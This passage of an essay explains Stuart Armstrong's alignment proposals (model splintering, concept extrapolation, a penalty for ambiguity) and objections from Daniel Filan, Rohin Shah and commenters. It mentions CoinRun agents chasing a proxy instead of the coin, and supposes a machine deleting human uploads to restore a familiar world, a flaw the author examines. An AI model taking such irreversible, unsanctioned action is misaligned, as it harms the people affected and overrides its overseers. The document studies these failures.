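The machine can't apply a penalty for ambiguity unless it can recognise ambiguity. Armstrong's later work addresses this problem. In a 2022 interview with AXRP, Armstrong, then at the company Aligned AI, describes *model splintering*, in which the concepts behind a goal break down as a system's picture of the world changes. *Concept extrapolation* means carrying those concepts over to the new picture. For example, when physicists adopted relativity, they replaced their concept of energy with a slightly different one that was clearly its successor.

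Aligned AI began with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling person has the word "happy" written across them and everyone else has the word "sad". A system trained to sort these pictures might be using the faces or the words. It is then shown pictures in which a smiling person has the word "sad". The system should detect that the faces and words no longer match, and produce a candidate goal based on each instead of settling on one.

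It is hard to know which features to separate. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures of one handwritten digit above another. A zero above a zero is labelled "zero", and a one above a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use hundreds, including the upper left curve of either zero. If the system also sees unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately. These pictures help identify which possibilities are worth considering, though they don't show which digit the label was about.

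Armstrong says this works with fairly ordinary gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, though it hadn't been clear in advance that it would. He gives no scores in the interview, so it doesn't show how well the method works. He also regards the pictures as a way to develop a theory, and wouldn't trust the method with a very powerful AI just because it could sort faces. He thought it could also help with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. Agents learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

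Even X's poverty involves a mild case of splintering. The rich X has only saved money while living in a warm house, so "save" and "save what is left after heating" have always meant the same thing in practice. A machine that studied the lives of poor people could learn that the two can differ, and keep both as candidates for what X wants.

This suggests measuring ambiguity by how far the reasonable candidates disagree about a situation. The table uses this measure, which can fail in two ways. If the machine never generates the right candidate, the others may agree and the situation will look clear. Armstrong believes that getting the right extrapolation among the candidates is harder than choosing between them.

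The machine can also consider too many theories of what X wants. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gives the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer almost every day. Everything X has done so far fits the theory that X wants a high bank balance, but it fits equally well with the theory that X wants a high balance until the blockchain gets one block longer and a low one after that. If the machine takes both theories seriously, X's preferences about the next day will always be ambiguous.

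Armstrong answers that people's values don't usually flip for no reason, and that people would say they don't want them to. He also expects odd candidates to cancel out. If someone values something at 1 today, a theory that they will value it at 0 tomorrow is about as odd as a theory that they will value it at 2, and these average 1. But Filan points out that averaging a value with its exact opposite gives zero, so the machine needs a reason to give the flip little weight from the start. Armstrong looks for one in simplicity and in people's meta-preferences. This seems fine for bank balances but less helpful for lossy uploads, where people could reasonably disagree about which candidates deserve any weight.

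If several candidates remain, the machine can look for a world that does fairly well on all of them. Armstrong mentions adding the logarithms of the scores as one method. Suppose one world scores 100 and 1 on two candidates, and another scores 20 on both. Adding the scores ranks the first world higher, by 101 to 40, but adding their logarithms ranks the second higher, by about 6.0 to 4.6. Armstrong calls this sort of conservative combination a placeholder, and it doesn't work when two candidates are directly opposed. The logarithm method also can't be applied directly to the lossy uploads, because a score of −15 has no real logarithm.

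### Changes people would have welcomed

A penalty for ambiguity always counts against the new situation, and Armstrong accepts that this adds some status quo bias. He imagines that Charles Babbage had finished his mechanical computer and programmed it to protect women. In middle-class Victorian England, someone who wore dresses almost certainly couldn't vote and, if married, couldn't own property. In a world where women voted, the traits that made up the Victorian concept of a woman would no longer all occur together, so the machine would penalize that world.

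Armstrong's defence is that other preferences can outweigh the penalty. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* notes that older ideas about sexuality have already broken down and that ideas about gender are doing so. People who want to respect their own reflection on these matters may be happy with the result. Armstrong has strong meta-preferences of this sort, but a machine serving a Victorian husband who had none would protect his prejudices.

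Concept extrapolation might have served the Victorians better than the avoidance rule. Armstrong says on AXRP that a fairly straight line runs from the claim that all men are created equal to votes for women, and he regards this as a successful extension of a moral value. A machine that could extend the value in this way would have a reason to support votes for women, whereas the avoidance rule alone gives it only a reason to resist them.

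Another reader tested the rule in reverse by asking whether, if we already lived in a world where everyone was happy and nobody could conceive of liberty, we should change to a world like ours. The reader found the answer unclear and decided that some status quo bias was justified. Armstrong replied that he wants to synthesise the values people actually have, so he gives those values special status. Losing them would be bad from our point of view. This is a reason for the machine to start from our values, but many of us also value being able to revise them.

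### When it is too late to stay out

The penalty for ambiguity doesn't affect the choice when every option is equally ambiguous, because it lowers all the scores by the same amount. Armstrong himself gives the example of an AI that knows its actions will lead people to deploy one of two new AI designs, both of which will push the world into unfamiliar situations.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks the AI should explain the options to the human and help them decide, as a good personal assistant would. If the human's answer would depend on the order of the questions, the AI can ask how they would like to be asked. If that fails too, it can choose at random or take an average. Asking is sensible, but choosing at random is a poor last resort for lossy uploads, where one of the options might be the end of humanity.

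Another commenter suggested that the AI should do nothing by default when no option seems acceptable. He admitted that this could paralyse it, and that people would have to keep it away from jobs where inaction is dangerous. Inaction can also commit us to one side of the question. When southern states began to leave the United States, the constitution seemed to forbid secession, but it was unclear whether the president could prevent it. Armstrong recounts that Lincoln's predecessor thought secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it, while Lincoln claimed war powers and tried to stop it. By then neither president could avoid the situation, and doing nothing would have let the states go.

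The rule could be dangerous once an ambiguous situation exists. In the table, lossy uploads score 3 and today's world scores 5. If people had already uploaded themselves, the rule would give a machine a reason to delete the uploads and raise new humans, if doing so could restore something like today's world. Armstrong doesn't intend this. He says we could prefer that willing slaves never come to exist, even though we might not want to change them once they do.

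He treats people who have been brainwashed into willing slavery differently from beings created as willing slaves, because only the brainwashed people had earlier preferences about their future selves. Changing them back would partly satisfy those preferences.

The designers could prevent the deletions by penalising the creation of an ambiguous situation instead of its existence. Armstrong's utility function can depend on the history of the world as well as its present state, so this is possible in principle. The machine would then be penalised for creating lossy uploads, and deleting them wouldn't remove the penalty.
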